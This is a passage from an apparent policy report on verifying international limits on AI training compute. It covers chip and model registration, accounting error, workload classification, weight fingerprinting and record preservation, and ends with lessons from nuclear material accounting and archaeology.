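Accounting with a 6 per cent error could therefore verify compliance with a limit of 10^27 at this cluster, and perhaps with one of 10^26 if auditors investigated any gap that persisted. It could not verify compliance with a limit of 10^25 by itself. To rule out a single run of 10^24 over a whole year, the auditors would have to account for all but 0.08 per cent of the cluster's computation.

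These times are the worst case, because an unexplained remainder often consists of scattered minutes on many different chips, which a developer cannot easily use to train a large model. But the same percentage represents much more compute for a whole country. A state with 5 million H100-equivalents and a 6 per cent error could hide a run of 10^27 FLOP in a little over three months. The state would have to combine chips at many sites, which makes training harder, though Baker and colleagues note that developers are getting better at training across sites.

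### Slow chips, idle chips and borrowed chips

A company could account for every chip-hour and still break the limit, because chip-hours alone do not show how many operations the chips performed. Suppose the company reports that a permitted job occupied the whole cluster for 30 days at 36 per cent of peak speed. If the chips really ran at 40 per cent, the job took only 27 days, and the other three were enough for a prohibited run of 10^25 FLOP.

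Baker and colleagues would look for this with sensors. Declared work that seems unnecessarily slow is a warning sign, as are chips that draw more power than the declared work needs. To interpret these signs, the verifier must know how fast a given job could have run on a given cluster, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) explain in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current chips supply few measurements of their own activity that an outsider can trust. They therefore tested whether timing and memory measurements could indicate how heavily a chip is in use.

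Idle time leaves a similar gap. If 7 per cent of the example cluster's monthly capacity were reported as idle but used at the normal rate, it would yield about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Auditors would need separate evidence, such as power readings, that the chips were idle.

Companies also use chips they don't own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and that it is unclear whether to count this compute as the developer's. A verifier could count it either way, as long as every company followed the same rule. Otherwise, a developer and its cloud provider could each leave the chips out, assuming that the other had reported them. An international verifier could avoid the ambiguity by requiring chip owners to identify all their large users.

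### Telling training from inference

A cutoff restricts training but usually lets companies keep serving their customers, so the verifier has to tell the two apart. A large training run used to look distinctive because thousands of chips worked in step for weeks and constantly exchanged large amounts of data, whereas chips answering customers' questions worked in smaller groups and exchanged much less.

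Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes to enforce this difference instead of detecting it. Hardware would cap the network traffic to each group of chips at a level high enough for inference but too low for frontier training. A separate device would send each customer's request to a randomly chosen group, to make it harder for the groups to train a model together. The verifier would not have to read the traffic or repeat any computation. The design aims to make it extremely inefficient to train a model larger than today's largest, so it suits a high limit better than a low one.

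Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference, because the model learns from outputs that it generates during the run. Generating them is inference, and it can take up most of the compute, as it did for AlphaGo Zero. For most of such a run, power readings would look much like those from serving customers. A cap on network traffic would probably not restrict this part of the run.

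Baker and colleagues therefore treat classifying workloads by power draw as a supplement to other checks. It can suggest whether a cluster is mainly training or serving, but it cannot show that a particular run was legal. The difficulty is greatest for strict limits on post-training. The cap of 10^23 FLOP in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft equals about 0.1 per cent of the example cluster's monthly work, and most of that compute could be spent generating answers that look like any others the cluster produces.

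The verifier then has to find out what happened to the answers. Larsen and Dean classify the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning as internal inference, and sort that inference by purpose. They also separately count customer conversations that a company later uses for training. But some customers have contracts that forbid the company from keeping their data. Their logs would contain token counts but no transcripts, so an auditor would have little evidence to work with if the company had recorded its own training work under such an account.

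Weight snapshots may be more useful here. A model that serves customers usually keeps the same weights for weeks, while reinforcement learning changes a model's weights repeatedly. Shavit suggests taking snapshots of inference chips as well as training chips. If a series of snapshots from chips that supposedly served one finished model had different fingerprints, the verifier would have good reason to look more closely.

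### What to do about a mismatch

Random checks can find violations too small to stand out in the accounts. On the example cluster, a secret run of 10^24 FLOP would take up 0.08 per cent of a year's chip-hours. If inspectors examined 2,900 randomly chosen chip-hours and could tell for certain what each was used for, they would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one from the secret run. That is few checks for a system that Cankaya expects to screen millions of jobs a day.

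If the check raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of cases, 2,900 checks will produce, on average, 29 false alarms and two or three real ones. Inspectors would have to investigate all of them without knowing which were real.

Cankaya explains that a check can fail because of cheating, a faulty memory chip or a mistake in the verifier's software, and the failure alone does not show which. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every failure as a violation, but a cheater can hide behind technical excuses if the verifier accepts them too readily. Cankaya would therefore test the system in advance to learn which errors normally occur, and have both sides agree on how to investigate failures. A company that could not produce the data behind a hash would fail outright, while a repeated computation that gave a different answer would lead to an investigation.

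The problem gets worse as the rules get vaguer. Cankaya would use AI agents to help judge whether a job served a forbidden purpose. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* expects such agents to flag so many innocent jobs that a cheat could persuade the verifier to ignore the flags. The commenter contrasts this with a fixed FLOP limit or a list of approved models. This is a point in favour of a compute cutoff, since any dispute would be about a specific number.

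Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier respond gradually, first asking for an explanation, then investigating a particular site, then monitoring that site more intrusively. If doubts remained, it could demand a temporary shutdown of the cluster or impose a partial penalty. When a company rents its chips, the verifier must also work out who was responsible. They would expect cloud providers to report suspicious customers, so a provider's failure to report one would count against it.

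The checks can deter violations without catching every one. A government that wants to remain in the agreement will be deterred if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the harm it would suffer if caught, exceeds what it expects to gain. A 50 per cent chance of getting caught might be enough to deter a secret run that gives a modest advantage. Even a 90 per cent chance might not deter a government that believed one more run would give it a decisive and lasting lead.

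### Assurance against secrecy

Closer monitoring also lets a rival learn more about the companies it inspects. Daley's August 2026 article in War on the Rocks considers this problem in a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Both would have to declare any training run above a set amount of compute in advance and allow monitoring of it. Laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters would keep records designed to reveal tampering, and a jointly run office would compare these records with lists of chips.

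To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, this office might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data passes between them. The answers could also reveal where the country's computing bottlenecks are and which sites work for the military. Daley draws on the arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos with biological laboratories. A silo has one purpose and stays in one place, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector who visits it may see valuable commercial secrets. A training cluster is large and visible like a silo, but it handles a mixture of work, like a fermenter.

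Daley's main claim is that solving one of these problems can make another worse. Better software helps the verifier detect a secret run, but it also extracts more information from data that the other side considered harmless. A government therefore has to consider what its rival could learn from the stored records in ten years as well as today. If it releases less, more doubt remains about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand closer inspection.

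In the accounting example, a more precise check could require a laboratory to reveal much more. If it published total chip-hours for each site every two weeks, a verifier might be able to account for its computing work with an error of several per cent. To explain all but 0.08 per cent of a cluster's work, the verifier would probably need records of individual jobs on individual chips. Those records would show how the laboratory runs its experiments, which is among the things it most wants to hide.

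Daley would require any monitoring system to separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected side see exactly what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. Cankaya's taps are meant to do this by sending the verifier only hashes and a short verdict, and by letting the company check each message before it leaves. Even the verdicts need limits, because the verifier's equipment could be made to fail on purpose to pass on a small piece of information. Cankaya would have both sides agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate. Daley says it is "conjecture" whether any such system would withstand a determined state.

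The agreement Daley considers would give each side warning of the other's large runs but would not cap them, so it is weaker than a cutoff and easier to verify. Two governments that mainly want to avoid being surprised by a run of 10^27 FLOP could accept an error of a few per cent at each large cluster, and inspectors could leave most of the work unexamined. A ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP would require inspectors to examine almost everything the same clusters do.

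## How would existing chips and models be brought under a cutoff on its first day?

A cutoff that covers only future training still needs a baseline declaration of existing chips and models, because developers could use existing chips for forbidden runs and pass off new models as old ones. Without one, if inspectors find an unfamiliar model above the limit two years after the cutoff, its owner can claim to have finished it before the cutoff, and nobody may be able to prove otherwise.

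Published proposals cover the declaration of chips in much more detail than the declaration of models. Scher and colleagues devote an article and a long appendix of their draft agreement to finding and registering chips. Their register doesn't list models, even though the agreement sets different limits for training old and new ones.

Scher and colleagues argue that governments should not ignore old chips, even though new ones will soon provide most of the world's computing power, because the risk depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, not on their share of the total. Ten thousand unmonitored H100s can train the same model no matter how many newer chips are monitored. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the verifier tracks every new chip from the factory, it has to look for hidden capacity only when the agreement starts.

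### Declaring and counting chips

Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, each government would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, move it into a declared facility and register it. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections to each other. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, so an owner could not remove working chips from it by reporting them as broken.

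*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a similar duty that also covers the machines that make chips. Advanced AI chips would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites and disposal sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. An inspector who found a rack of chips in an ordinary warehouse could then establish a violation without working out what the chips had been computing.

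Checking the declared chips is fairly easy. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors match chip identifiers to the declared inventory and look for signs of tampering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates such a count as highly feasible within a year. Inspectors could check a sample instead of every chip. If an owner had secretly moved 1 per cent of a site's registered chips elsewhere, checking 300 randomly chosen serial numbers would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

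Inspectors cannot find unregistered chips by counting the registered ones. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check a declared data centre's design as well as its contents, as nuclear inspectors do, to make sure it has no hidden rooms. To find chips at other sites, Scher and colleagues would use sales records from the past few years, held by chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and by server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Domestic authorities would compare the complete records with the register, while foreign inspectors would check samples. Baker and colleagues would also ask suppliers of other specialised data centre equipment, which a hidden site would need as well.

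Sales records are less useful once chips reach the black market. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. They suggest sting operations against dealers and payments to owners who come forward. Governments would also buy broken chips so that no one could repair them and use them at an unmonitored site. A firmware update could make chips report their location, but owners who want to hide their chips could decline to install it.

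Scher and colleagues propose then consolidating the chips into fewer places. Large data centres could stay where they are if their operators installed monitoring equipment. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move them to a monitored facility, but could keep the chips as their property and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would have fewer sites to visit, and the chips would be easier to shut down if a government broke the agreement.

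### Owners and users

Investigators could start from existing records of who owns most frontier AI chips. Using data from Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are listed under China with no company named, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

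They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest possible hidden cluster. A single site with a million H100-equivalents running at 40 per cent of peak speed could perform 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours, but it would draw about a gigawatt of power, so its owner could hardly hide it. The more realistic danger is that the missing chips are spread across many smaller sites.

The 20.2 million figure is probably a count of H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI uses that unit for its world total, which had passed 15 million by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If the 20.2 million is also in H100-equivalents, inspectors counting physical chips should expect a different number, because one new chip can have the computing power of several H100s.

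Epoch AI builds its estimates from company disclosures, analysts' research and media reports, and attributes ownership informally. A government that could demand sales contracts should be able to make more accurate estimates. It would also need the chips' addresses, because knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's separate catalogue of data centres, which covers only large facilities, locates just 15 per cent of the chips.

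Ownership also doesn't show who is using a chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use for training and inference. Google holds about a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and rents some of it to other companies. A register of owners could therefore list every chip used in a forbidden training run without naming the developer.

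Al Ramiah and colleagues and *A Narrow Path* would fill this gap by requiring cloud providers to identify their customers, much as banks must. Providers could start by declaring every customer renting more than a set amount of computing power on the cutoff date, which would help the verifier find runs already in progress on rented chips. They would need to check whether several accounts belonged to the same customer, since a developer could otherwise split a large run among them. These first-day details are an inference from the general duty to identify customers.

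### What a search could miss

Data centres are identifiable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs an array of cooling towers, which is unusual for a building that may cover only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American figures showing that 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

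The estimate that data centres can be reliably detected above about 10 megawatts comes from a single study of satellite images. The study's software found every data centre above that size in the sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Electricity records can help, but cryptocurrency mines and paper mills also draw a steady 10 megawatts. An owner who generates power on site may not appear in the records.

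These limits apply to sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even an actively concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though the largest would be difficult to hide.

They therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other enforcement measures as compute limits get lower. If inspectors cannot tell what a known data centre is doing, they can have its power cut off. If they cannot track new chips, governments can halt production at the few factories that make them. Both remedies still work under a low limit, though at greater expense. But a lower limit also makes smaller hidden sites dangerous, and inspectors cannot shut down the ones they have not found.

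Scher and colleagues would search for the largest clusters first. The table compares their schedule with how long clusters of different sizes, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, would take to reach two possible limits.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Target for monitoring all larger clusters | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 3 days | 1 month |
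| 1,000 | Day 10 | 1 month | 9.5 months |
| 100 | Day 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 16 | Year 2 | 5 years | 50 years |

By this arithmetic, inspectors who kept to the schedule would find hidden clusters before they could exceed a limit of 10^25 FLOP, but might not find them before they exceeded the 10^24 that Scher and colleagues propose. A cluster of just under 10,000 H100-equivalents could exceed 10^24 in three days, but inspectors might not find it until day 10. A cluster of just under 1,000 would need a month, and inspectors might not find it until day 100. A cluster of just under 100 would need less than ten months, but the search for clusters of that size would continue into the second year.

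Scher and colleagues' estimates assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, which makes training about two and a half times as fast. Sixteen H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in two years instead of five. The gaps at 10^24 FLOP would be wider, but the schedule would still be just fast enough for 10^25. Owners would have to report their clusters from the first day, so these gaps matter only for clusters that someone hides or forgets to report.

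A government might itself hide chips. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding some, so they recommend that both gather intelligence before the agreement starts. Inspectors could also visit suspected sites with 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country. But every member of the agreement's Executive Council would have to consent to each visit, and the council would at first consist of the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory, though a veto would look suspicious.

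### Why 16 chips, and why a memory limit

Scher and colleagues exempt clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents because finding all of them would be impractical and few would pose much danger. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so ordinary computer owners would not break the rule by accident. A cluster of this size would need years to reach the agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP for training new models, but it could reach the lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training existing ones in about six months at 40 per cent utilisation. The post-training limit would therefore be much easier to evade with an exempt cluster.

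The original definition measured clusters by their speed and treated chips in different places as a single cluster if they had a fast enough connection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later found that a developer could get around this definition by dividing a training run among many small sites, each below the registration limit, connected over the internet. The agreement already prohibited this, but if inspectors discovered one site, its owner could deny that it belonged to a larger network.

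Some older chips have as much memory as an H100 but are much slower, so a limit on speed alone allows more of them at each site. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes an added limit on memory, which chips need to hold the model and intermediate results during training. Under this limit, a cluster also has to be registered if its AI chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s.

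MIRI estimates that the memory limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a leading model in this way and require five times as many sites. The developer would have to explain more purchases and trust more technicians to keep the secret. That would make the scheme easier to detect, but MIRI overstates the effect when it says the limit closes the loophole. The estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has yet tried.

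### Dating a model

A chip's serial number and sales record show roughly when it was made, but the date on a model's weights file is not reliable evidence of when the model was trained, because anyone can change it.

Commitments, which are fingerprints of the weights lodged by the cutoff date, could prevent backdating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version of Shavit's design in which chips send fingerprints taken during training to a server that the verifier trusts. It says the design needs more research and development. Applying the same idea to finished models is an inference from that work, but it would be simpler because it requires no special chips:

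1. By the cutoff date, each owner computes a fingerprint of every file of model weights.
2. The owner sends these fingerprints to the verifier, which records when they arrived. Under a treaty, rival states could each keep a copy, so that neither could alter the list alone.
3. If a question about a model arises later, the owner produces the file. The verifier calculates its fingerprint again and looks for it on the list.

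Changing even one number in the weights would produce a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to create a different file with the same fingerprint. A match would therefore prove that the exact file existed when the owner lodged its fingerprint. Fingerprinting would also be quick. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so a computer that processes a gigabyte per second could fingerprint it in less than 15 minutes.

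The fingerprint would not reveal the weights, so a government could register a secret military model without handing it over. The number of fingerprints might still be sensitive, because it would show how many models the owner had. The owner could hide that number by submitting one fingerprint of its whole list and later revealing only the entries in dispute, but then the verifier would not know how many models there were.

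A matching fingerprint doesn't show who trained the model, whether the owner had the right to use it, or how much compute went into it. Models trained with 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP can have files of the same size. The owner would have to declare the compute separately, and the verifier would need other evidence to check it.

The list also could not show that an owner had registered everything. A company could leave out its best model and use it in secret. If inspectors found that model later, the missing fingerprint would not prove that it was trained after the cutoff, since the company might have forgotten or chosen not to register it.

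The rule could presume that any unregistered model above the limit was trained after the cutoff date, unless its owner could prove otherwise. Owners would then have a strong reason to register every model they wanted to use openly. The presumption would do less to deter an owner who planned to keep a model secret. It would also be harsh on a company that had overlooked an old model file, especially if the penalty were destroying the model.

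Models with published weights would be the easiest to confirm as predating the cutoff. The verifier could download and fingerprint them, and thousands of other people would have copies from before the cutoff. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, many of them openly available, so a list of finished models might be short.

A list of every model version would be much longer, because developers save checkpoints during training, make fine-tuned variants and compress models so they cost less to run. Each version has its own fingerprint, even if it differs from another only in file format. An owner that registered only the original would later have to show how it produced the compressed version, for example by repeating the conversion in front of inspectors. Registering every version that existed on the cutoff date would be simpler.

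Registering a half-trained model would not let its owner finish it under the exemption, because further training would change the weights and the model would no longer match the registered file. The owner would have to declare the extra training, which would count towards whatever limit applied to old models. If a developer presented this training as a new run, the list could help expose it when the run's first checkpoint matched a registered file. But the developer could avoid an exact match by slightly changing the weights beforehand, so the verifier would also have to compare the weights themselves.

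### Preserving records

Checking the declared compute of an old model requires records of its training. Scher and colleagues would require code, data and a compute estimate for new runs above 10^22 FLOP, but their agreement would not require developers to keep records of earlier ones. A developer could therefore meet every requirement on the first day and then delete the evidence needed to check its declaration.

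A preservation order, like those that courts issue to parties in a lawsuit, would forbid developers from deleting records of past training. It would have to cover chip logs, job schedules, cloud bills, training code, lists of training data and saved checkpoints. Companies routinely delete many of these to save space, so the order would have to take effect as early as possible, preferably when governments announced the agreement. If it started only on the cutoff date, developers would have months to delete the records first.

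Storage would not be a serious obstacle. A thousand weights-only checkpoints of Llama 3.1 405B would take up about 810 terabytes, which is manageable for a company that can afford to train such a model. Privacy would be a harder problem, because some logs contain customers' conversations that the company has promised to delete. The order could exempt the text but require the company to keep each job's time, model and token count.

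Old checkpoints are also working models. If the agreement required a developer to give up a model, preserving its checkpoints would leave the developer with slightly less trained versions of it. The developer could encrypt the checkpoints and give the verifier part of the key, so that neither could decrypt them alone.

Developers could submit fingerprints of the preserved records along with those of their models. This would reveal any later changes, but it would not show whether the records were accurate in the first place, since a developer could have falsified its logs before submitting the fingerprints.

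### Time to correct mistakes

The first declarations will contain honest errors. A university may forget a cluster, or a company may count the same chips twice after a merger. If every error were a violation, owners who discovered one would have a reason to keep quiet. A grace period would let them correct it without penalty. Scher and colleagues' agreement gives governments 120 days to compile the first register of chips but has no separate amnesty for later corrections.

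A grace period for declaring chips would be fairly safe, because inspectors could count the chips whenever owners declared them. Owners would still have to explain how they had used the chips since the cutoff date, because a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents declared a month after the cutoff could already have completed a training run of 10^24 FLOP.

Owners would have to submit fingerprints of existing models by the cutoff date. If they had another 60 days, a company with 10,000 H100-equivalents could train two new models with 10^25 FLOP each and register both as old. Owners could have longer to correct the accompanying descriptions, such as the estimate of training compute, which may take weeks to reconstruct from old logs.

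An owner that found a forgotten model after the deadline could still try to prove the model's age with evidence from someone else, such as a dated copy held by an outside tester or a customer. The owner's own records would be weaker evidence, since it could have backdated them.

An amnesty could also tempt a government to declare only what its rival had already found and wait to see whether anyone noticed the rest. Each side should therefore keep its estimate of the other's chips secret until the period for corrections closes. Leaving anything out would be riskier for a government that did not know what its rival had seen.

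## What have attempts to audit past nuclear production shown?

The nuclear dispute over whether a production ban should cover existing stocks has lasted more than thirty years. In that time, physicists and inspectors have developed ways to check how much each state produced. They can estimate the lifetime output of some reactors to within a few per cent, and in 1992 they needed only about two months to find that a North Korean declaration was inconsistent. But a small percentage error can still hide enough material for many weapons, and even the United States cannot account for 2.4 tonnes of its own plutonium.

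### The dispute over existing stocks

Producing fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium) is the hardest and most expensive part of making a nuclear weapon. In September 1993, President Bill Clinton proposed a worldwide ban on producing it for weapons. The UN General Assembly called for negotiations that December, and the proposed Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty went to the Conference on Disarmament, a body in Geneva that decides by consensus.

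Its members disagreed from the start about what the treaty should cover. Gerald Shannon, the Canadian ambassador who consulted them, reported in March 1995 that some wanted to ban only future production, while others wanted to cover existing stocks as well. Under his mandate for the talks, the conference would negotiate a ban on production, but any delegation could raise past production once negotiations began. The conference could therefore agree to negotiate without first settling the disagreement.

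Pakistan, Egypt and Iran were among the states that wanted the treaty to cover existing stocks. The five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) refused, as did India. *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2014) points out that a production ban would not constrain the nuclear forces of any of the five. It cites estimates that Russia had 128 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium and Pakistan 0.14 tonnes. Pakistan, which worries most about India, argues that a ban on new production alone would target Pakistan. A state that is behind in AI might similarly object to a rule that covers only future training.

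States also disagreed about verification. In 2004, the United States opposed including inspections, arguing that nobody could effectively verify the treaty. President Barack Obama reversed that position in April 2009, and the conference agreed the next month to set up a negotiating committee. Pakistan then blocked the plan, and substantive negotiations have still not begun. Leaving the scope open produced a mandate in 1995 but no treaty. The consensus rule is also to blame, since it lets one state block all the others.

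### Reading a reactor's history from its graphite

A state can falsify its production records, so Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, proposed looking for physical evidence in the plants themselves. Many reactors built to make plutonium hold their uranium fuel in a large stack of graphite, a form of carbon. Operators regularly replace the fuel, but the graphite stays in place for the reactor's whole life. Inspectors can use it to estimate past production in four steps:

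1. Uranium atoms in the fuel split and release neutrons. Other uranium atoms absorb some of these neutrons and turn into plutonium, at a rate of about one gram per megawatt-day of heat.
2. Some neutrons strike impurities in the graphite instead and turn one isotope into another. (Isotopes are forms of an element that differ in their number of neutrons.)
3. Inspectors take samples from several parts of the graphite and measure how much the isotopes have changed. From this they calculate how many neutrons passed through each part.
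4. A computer model of the reactor converts those neutron totals into an estimate of the plutonium produced.

Fetter looked for isotopes that last at least a century, are almost absent from nature and cannot come from leaking fuel. Of 67 long-lived candidates, only ten met all his criteria. He preferred calcium-41 and nickel-59 to carbon-14, which seemed the obvious choice for graphite, because nitrogen also turns into carbon-14, and eight parts per million of nitrogen produce as much of it as the graphite's own carbon. He expected an accuracy of about 10 per cent if the state supplied genuine details of the reactor's design and operation.

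Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States improved on this by comparing isotopes of the same impurity. PNNL's *Feasibility of Isotopic Measurements* (2001) calls this the graphite isotope ratio method. For example, neutrons use up boron-10 much faster than boron-11, so the less boron-10 remains relative to boron-11, the more neutrons the graphite has absorbed. The ratio does not depend on how much boron the graphite originally contained, which varies widely. Wood and colleagues, who worked at PNNL, report a standard error below 2 per cent for the lifetime output of a well-documented graphite reactor. The laboratory demonstrated the method at full scale in 1995–96 on a commercial reactor at Trawsfynydd in Wales.

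Wood and colleagues also calculated how accurate the method could be for Russia, whose thirteen production reactors made an estimated 145 tonnes of plutonium. The error for each reactor would be about 3 per cent, including uncertainty about losses when workers extracted the plutonium from the fuel. Independent errors partly cancel out in a total, so the error for all thirteen would be about 1.5 tonnes, or 1 per cent, compared with 8 tonnes for estimates from historical research. The errors would instead accumulate if the inspectors' model were wrong in the same way for every reactor.

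Even 1.5 tonnes of plutonium would be enough for about 180 bombs, based on the benchmark of 8 kilograms per bomb used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. When Wood and colleagues wrote, no government had formally used the method to verify a declaration.

The method gives only a lifetime total, so it cannot show how much plutonium a reactor made before or after a particular date. Some reactors, mainly those that use heavy water instead of graphite, have also produced tritium, and Fetter found it virtually impossible to tell from the neutron total how much of each material a reactor had made. Wood and colleagues also warned that sampling an old reactor at Hanford, a plutonium site in Washington State, would cost much more after workers sealed its core.

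Highly enriched uranium is harder to audit. Enrichment plants leave depleted uranium, called tails, but 1,000 kilograms of tails could come from making either 5.5 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium or 220 kilograms of reactor fuel. Fetter proposed distinguishing the two by the ratio of uranium-235 to the rare isotope uranium-234, which is 10 to 12 per cent higher in tails from bomb-grade production. However, the uranium-234 content of natural ore can vary by more than 10 per cent, so inspectors would probably need to know which ore the plant had used. Twenty years later, Wood and colleagues still had no established method for uranium. They cite an uncertainty of 120 tonnes for Russia, more than all the highly enriched uranium produced outside Russia and the United States.

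### Reconstructing a week at a Norwegian reactor

Operating records can provide dates that graphite measurements cannot. In *Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology*, Reistad, Glaser and colleagues (2022) tested how well such records could reveal the history of JEEP II, a small research reactor at Kjeller in Norway that ran from 1966 to 2018. Its archive contained handwritten logbooks, paper rolls from chart recorders and, from the early 2000s, digital files.

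They compared two sets of readings from a week in early 2010. Radiation detectors around the reactor had saved a digital reading every 20 seconds, and a paper chart had recorded how much the cooling water warmed as it passed through the core. Both readings rise and fall with the reactor's power, but they come from separate instruments, so a forger would have had to alter both consistently.

The two sets matched. On 6 February, the reactor shut down six times. Over the week, it produced 9.36 megawatt-days of energy, 66.9 per cent of what it could have produced at full power. By Fetter's rule of thumb, a plutonium-production reactor that released this much energy would have made about nine grams of plutonium. Auditors who repeated the calculation for every week, and knew when operators had changed the fuel, could estimate a production reactor's lifetime plutonium output.

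The result is encouraging, but the test was easy. It covered one week out of 52 years, at a civilian reactor whose design never changed and whose owner wanted the project to succeed. A staff member with long experience of running the reactor had to explain some of the entries. Only about 75 chart rolls survived, all from 2008 to 2013, and the label on their shelf said to discard them after five years. The logbooks and digital files were better preserved, and Reistad and colleagues believe they could use them to gradually reconstruct the reactor's history.

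They also published a cryptographic fingerprint of that week's digital file, which they accessed in July 2021. Anyone can use the fingerprint to check whether the file has changed since then, but not whether someone altered it during the previous eleven years. Fetter wrote in 1993 that laboratories can test the age of paper and ink, but that a state could alter computer files easily and without detection.

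Reistad and colleagues accept that inspectors with good reason to doubt the records would probably go back to physical samples. They also question why a cheater would forge an archive when it could simply claim to have lost it. Documents are therefore most useful when the owner is willing to cooperate but the other side wants more than a promise.

### Material unaccounted for

Even honest records seldom match the material in storage exactly. Nuclear accountants call the gap "material unaccounted for", and calculate it as follows:

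Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The closing stock comes from a physical count, and a positive result means some material appears to be missing. The usual causes are imprecise measurements, clerical errors, and material that stuck to pipes and filters or went into waste without anyone measuring it properly. But until someone finds the cause, theft or secret diversion remains possible.

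American officials use the term "inventory difference". *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of the government's 1996 history of its plutonium, defines this as the difference between the amount in the accounts and the amount found by a physical inventory. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012) gives the most recent full account:

| Item | Tonnes of plutonium |
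|---|---|
| Produced or acquired | 111.7 |
| Removed, including waste, weapons tests and radioactive decay | −14.0 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 |
| Expected stock | 97.8 |
| Actual stock in September 2009 | 95.4 |
| Unaccounted for | 2.4 |

The department believes that much of the missing plutonium went into waste. Hanford accounts for 1.1 tonnes of the gap and Rocky Flats, a former weapons factory in Colorado, for 0.9. The department attributes 0.8 tonnes of the Rocky Flats gap to waste sent to Idaho in the 1950s and 1960s. The total gap was 2.8 tonnes in 1994, before workers recovered 0.4 tonnes while clearing out the two sites.

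The waste figures are uncertain too. Between 1994 and 2009, the department's estimate of the plutonium in waste rose from 3.9 to 9.7 tonnes. New waste accounted for 4.4 tonnes of the increase, and most of the rest came from corrections to older estimates. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* gives a preliminary figure of 12.7 tonnes for the same sites and years.

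The accounts record only 7.8 tonnes as discarded. If the waste contains 9.7 tonnes, the additional 1.9 tonnes would explain most of the gap. If it contains 12.7 tonnes, the additional 4.9 tonnes would be twice the gap, and the accounts would have to contain another error, such as an underestimate of production. A foreign inspector would probably do worse, because the United States was auditing itself with full access to its own sites, staff and surviving records.

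A gap of 2.4 tonnes is about 2 per cent of the plutonium the United States produced or acquired, but it would be enough for 300 bombs at 8 kilograms each. Wood and colleagues list North Korea's stock as about 30 kilograms, and 2 per cent of that would be 0.6 kilograms, far too little for a bomb. Inspectors can thus accept a percentage error in a small programme that would be alarming in a large one. The gap also matters more as states disarm, because an extra 300 bombs would make limited difference to a country with thousands but would be decisive if everyone else had none.

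### Testing two declarations

South Africa accepted full international inspections in September 1991 and declared its nuclear facilities and material. The IAEA's member states then asked the agency to verify that the declaration was complete, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. This was harder than counting what had been declared, because the country had run an enrichment plant outside international inspection for more than a decade. Fetter noted that some people doubted South Africa's figure for highly enriched uranium.

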